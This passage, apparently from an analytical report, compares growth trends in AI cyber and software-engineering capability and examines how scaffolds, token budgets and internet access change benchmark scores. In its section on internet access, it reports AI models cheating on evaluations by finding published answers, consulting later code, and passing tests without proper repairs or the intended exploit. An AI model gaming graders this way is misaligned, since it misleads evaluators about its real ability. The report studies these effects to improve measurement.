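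Subtracting cyber from the total would not isolate software either, because the same published overall and cyber trends could fit software growing either slower or faster than cyber. In May, CAISI gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Suppose that overall ability was a simple average of these five domains, and that it grew by 300 points a year while cyber grew by 360. The other four domains would then have grown by a total of 5 × 300 − 360 = 1,140 points a year. If natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics each grew by 320 points, software grew by 1,140 − 960 = 180, half as fast as cyber. If they each grew by 230, software grew by 1,140 − 690 = 450, a quarter faster than cyber.

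CAISI could easily add a trend line for software alone, but it would rest on only three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, the test on which Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5, would have to link the older models to the newer ones. PortBench ranks those two models in the opposite order, so the slope could depend on how much weight each benchmark received. CAISI would need to show the line with each benchmark left out in turn, as AISI did with individual models for its cyber doubling time.

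## Experiments that change the agent, the token budget or internet access

A score can rise even if the model stays the same. AISI raised one model's cyber success rate by nearly 10 percentage points by improving its scaffold, and a larger token budget made the institute's trend for recent models about 60% steeper. Neither institute seems to have varied the agent, token budget and internet access for the same models in both cyber and software engineering. The experiments give only a rough idea of how much test conditions could change the gap between the two trends.

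### Better scaffolds

The Trends Report describes two experiments with scaffolds. In the cyber experiment, UK AISI kept the same model and limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Its engineers spent two weeks improving the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), the command-line tool and the way the agent handled long tasks. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

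The best scaffold also reached 25% success with about 13% of the tokens that a non-optimised one needed. At that success rate, improving the scaffold had the same effect as multiplying the token budget by about 7.7 (1 / 0.13).

In AISI's cyber tests, the best success rate on apprentice tasks rose by about 5.9 points per quarter between late 2023 and autumn 2025. At that rate, the ten-point gain from two weeks of work on a scaffold equals about five months of growth. The comparison is rough because the scaffold experiment probably used a different mix of tasks.

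AISI may also have overstated the gain. In its main text, it reports the result for the "development set", the tasks on which engineers try out their changes, but in its note on the chart, it describes the development tasks as separate from the scored ones. If the engineers tuned the scaffold on the tasks they used to score it, part of the gain might not carry over to new tasks.

In the software experiment, UK AISI compared SWE-bench results over time for the strongest model with a simple scaffold and the same model with the best scaffold built by outside developers. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the outside scaffolds gave an "almost 40% increase in average success rate".

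AISI did not specify whether the 40% software gain is relative or in percentage points. It is probably relative, because AISI wrote "percentage points" for the cyber gain. If the simple agent solved 40% of the problems, a relative gain of 40% would take it to 56%, but a gain of 40 points would take it to 80%. A relative gain would still exceed the 10-point cyber gain if the simple agent solved more than 25% of the problems. However, the cyber experiment started from AISI's previous best scaffold, which left less room for improvement.

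The gap on software tasks narrowed after late 2024, as the simple agent's scores rose faster than the best agent's. The growth rate in software therefore depends on which agent an evaluator follows. UK AISI suggested that the gap may have narrowed because scaffolds are losing their advantage, because scaffold developers have not caught up with the newest models, or because the benchmark is close to saturation.

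### The international network's joint exercise

In its third joint testing exercise, in 2025, an international network of AI institutes changed the settings of cyber tests one at a time. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, which they called Model E and Model F. The models attempted the 40 Cybench challenges and 79 easier ones from the public Intercode set. The baseline was ten attempts per task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

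The choice of benchmark affected success rates most. In the runs used to compare prompts, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode tasks and 10.5% of Cybench tasks, a gap of 57 percentage points. Changing the prompt lowered a model's success rate by at most 5.7 points (Model F on Intercode), and prompts had no statistically significant effect overall.

Removing the Python tool or the command-line tools also had no significant effect on success, because the models usually found another way to run the same code. But working around the missing Python tool increased token use on Intercode about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. A poor scaffold may therefore do little harm when the token limit is high but much more when it is low.

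Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Model E did worse at temperatures above 0.85, while Model F changed little, possibly because its other settings already restricted the variety of its output. The summary of key findings swaps the two models, but the detailed results consistently show the decline in Model E.

Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E had used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, yet it made little use of the additional ones, so reaching the limit does not necessarily mean that the limit caused the failure. The model often repeated itself, and in 28.9% of its attempts it made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row.

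The exercise also supports AISI's later decision to reduce the number of attempts per task. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts gave nearly as much information as ten.

Technical faults were a bigger concern. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of Model E's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, a wrong file name in the instructions caused four of ten attempts to fail. A better model might have worked around such faults, so repairing a test between two model releases could be mistaken for model progress.

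The exercise had no software engineering tests, and both models were much weaker than the leading models of 2026. Its result for token budgets did not hold for later models.

### More tokens help cyber for longer

In March 2026, AISI reported that extra budget had rarely changed cyber results for models released before about November 2025. AISI and Irregular had given older and newer models much larger budgets, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's. Both groups improved, but the newer models gained more.

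AISI found that cyber success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI wrote that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling.

Software scores also depend on the token budget, but at least one benchmark levels off sooner. AISI reported in July 2026 that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, again without specifying whether the improvement was relative or absolute. McFadyen and colleagues measured performance at larger budgets than evaluators typically use. Daggers mark calculated figures.

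| Software benchmark | Increase in budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling† |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 to 10 million tokens | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 to 30 million tokens | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 |

On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. All six models on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million, while the results on SWE-Bench Pro were mixed. The bar was low, since a model counted as "still improving" if its latest gain was equivalent to at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling.

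TerminalBench therefore behaves more like the cyber tests than SWE-Bench Pro does, as it did in the comparison of older and newer models. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help most when a model can use them to search, revise its work and check the results. Whether a task allows this may matter more than whether it counts as cyber or software.

Feedback affected the software scores more than the largest budget increases did. Letting a model submit more than one answer added an average of 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 10.4 on TerminalBench. The SWE-Bench Pro gain was 16.0 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct and 12.7 when it did not. Models in AISI's cyber tests were told when they had succeeded, so comparing their scores with software scores based on a single submission would put software at a disadvantage.

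### How unequal budgets can separate two trends

The cyber and software trends can diverge even if each field's token budget stays fixed over time, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Suppose an older model gains 2 points from each doubling of its budget and a newer one gains 5, and each is exactly as good at cyber as at software. With 2 million tokens, they score 30% and 40%. Raising the budget to 16 million tokens, which is three doublings, would bring them to 36% and 55%, so the gap between them would be 19 points instead of 10.

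| Budget for older model | Budget for newer model | Older model | Newer model | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2 million | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| 16 million | 16 million | 36% | 55% | 19 points |
| 2 million | 16 million | 30% | 55% | 25 points |

If an evaluator always used 2 million tokens for software and 16 million for cyber, cyber would seem to improve almost twice as fast as software. If the evaluator raised the cyber budget only when the newer model came out, cyber would seem to improve two and a half times as fast. AISI's results on expert cyber tasks may overstate progress in this second way, because its token limit in 2026 was 20 times the limit it probably used in 2025.

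CAISI's limit for SWE-bench Verified is 500,000 weighted tokens, half its limit for CTF-Archive and PortBench, but the smaller limit may be less restrictive. In the earlier example, about 20 million ordinary tokens counted as 830,000 weighted tokens. With the same mix of input and output, the SWE-bench limit would be about 12 million ordinary tokens and the CTF-Archive limit about 24 million.

If SWE-bench Verified behaves like SWE-Bench Pro, its scores would already be close to levelling off at 12 million tokens, whereas AISI's cyber scores were still rising well beyond 24 million. But the conversion depends heavily on how often a model rereads its earlier work, and CAISI does not seem to have published how success varies with tokens for these three benchmarks.

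Longer tasks need more tokens in both fields. AISI compared the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens on 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to human completion time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. As models become able to attempt longer tasks, the same token limit therefore lowers their scores more.

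The token budget has a large effect on time horizons. UK AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its cyber horizons. In July, it found that the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million. The estimated 80% horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The exact horizon is uncertain because no task in the suite is that long, but the increase is far larger than the difference between AISI's cyber and software growth rates.

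### Answers on the internet

Internet access can make a test easier than intended, because old hacking challenges and software faults often have published solutions. CAISI used an AI tool to search the records of past tests for cheating, and people checked the cases where it succeeded. It did not run the same model with and without access. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, gives the share of all attempts that succeeded through cheating. CAISI published the details in late 2025.

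| Benchmark | Tasks | How models succeeded | Cases found | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Found the answer or a solution online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Consulted a later version of the code | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Passed the tests without a proper repair | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench | 15 | Achieved the required effect without exploiting the intended flaw | Several models | 4.8% |

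The shares are lower bounds because the tool could have missed cases. Only the Cybench cases and o3's two cases on SWE-bench Verified involved answers found online. In the other cases, the models exploited weaknesses in the grading, which blocking internet access would not necessarily prevent.

CAISI gave each model one attempt per task on SWE-bench Verified, so o3's two cases directly added only 2 / 498, or 0.4 points, to its score. The effect on Cybench is harder to calculate because the number of attempts varied. Four cases made up 0.3% of attempts, which implies about 1,300 attempts in total. With 40 tasks and 11 to 14 models, each model averaged two to three attempts per task. If GPT-5 had the same number, its three cases added roughly 2.5 to 4 points to its score.

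That is too little to explain GPT-5's 24-point lead over the next model in CAISI's published Cybench results, but it could change the ranking of two models with close scores. The problem may grow as models get better at searching. GPT-5 and o3 were the only models the review found solving Cybench challenges this way, and both were among the most capable it covered.

When CAISI collected the SWE-bench records, it allowed internet access so that models could install the software they needed. It wrote that it was updating this setup and would adopt changes that closed loopholes in CVE-Bench. Hamin and Edelman also recommend clearer rules for models and routine checks of test records. CAISI's 2026 evaluations used 489 SWE-bench tasks instead of 498, but it is unclear whether this change was related to the review.

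Blocking the internet entirely can make scores too low. In the network's exercise, an automated scan flagged internet access failures in nearly all of the roughly 40 hard Intercode tasks. Some tasks required a file from the internet that the model could not reach. UK AISI allowed access in one of its 2026 cyber evaluations because a human attacker would have it. Two cyber scores can therefore differ because only one model could look things up online.

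UK AISI's review of cheating in its cyber tests covered newer models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates are much higher than CAISI's, but they include unsuccessful cheating. UK AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more.

GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was also higher than GPT-5.5's 11.4%, although GPT-5.5 scored 19 points higher on expert tasks. Cheating is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's lead, unless its attempts succeeded much more often.

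### Which effects bring the trends together or separate them?

A test condition changes the gap between two growth rates only if it affects older and newer models differently, and does so more in one field than in the other. Let c₁ and c₂ be the number of points that a condition adds to an older and a newer model's cyber scores, and s₁ and s₂ the points it adds to their software scores. The error in the difference between cyber and software growth is then

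(c₂ − c₁) − (s₂ − s₁)

A better scaffold doesn't distort measured growth if it adds 10 points to every score, but if it adds 10 points only to the newer model's cyber score, cyber growth appears 10 points too high.

Changing the scaffold usually moves cyber and software scores in the same direction, but improving it in only one field could reverse a close comparison. In the Trends Report, the odds of success grew 10.1-fold on apprentice cyber tasks and, taking the printed limits at face value, at least 12.7-fold on long software tasks. If AISI's improved scaffold had raised the final apprentice score from 50% to 60%, the odds would have been 1.5 instead of 1. Cyber odds would then have grown 15.2-fold from their starting value of 0.099, more than the 12.7-fold software figure.

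Token limits are more likely to make the cyber and software trends differ. A low limit reduces newer models' scores most, and it probably reduces cyber scores more than scores on tests like SWE-Bench Pro. If the 60% steeper trend also applied to AISI's cyber estimate since late 2024, the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to 2.9 months (4.7 / 1.6). Cyber horizons would then go from growing slightly more slowly than software horizons, which doubled every 4.2 months, to growing faster. This calculation is rough because the 60% comes from a shorter period and METR's software horizons might also rise with larger budgets.

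Agents score higher in both cyber and software engineering when they can find answers online, but CAISI's review suggests the effect is slightly larger in cyber. GPT-5 gained a few points on Cybench and apparently none on SWE-bench Verified. Allowing repeated submissions also raises scores on both software benchmarks. On TerminalBench, newer models tended to gain less from repeated submissions, so allowing them could make growth on that test look slower.

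Other conditions could make cyber and software look more alike than they are. If a model has trouble with a scaffold's tools, it will lose points in both. In the network's exercise, Model F tried to use a nonexistent tool in 33% of its attempts, compared with 2% for Model E. An unsuitable temperature could also lower a model's scores in both fields. These effects may explain some of the 0.97 correlation between CTF-Archive and PortBench, which share a scaffold and a budget.
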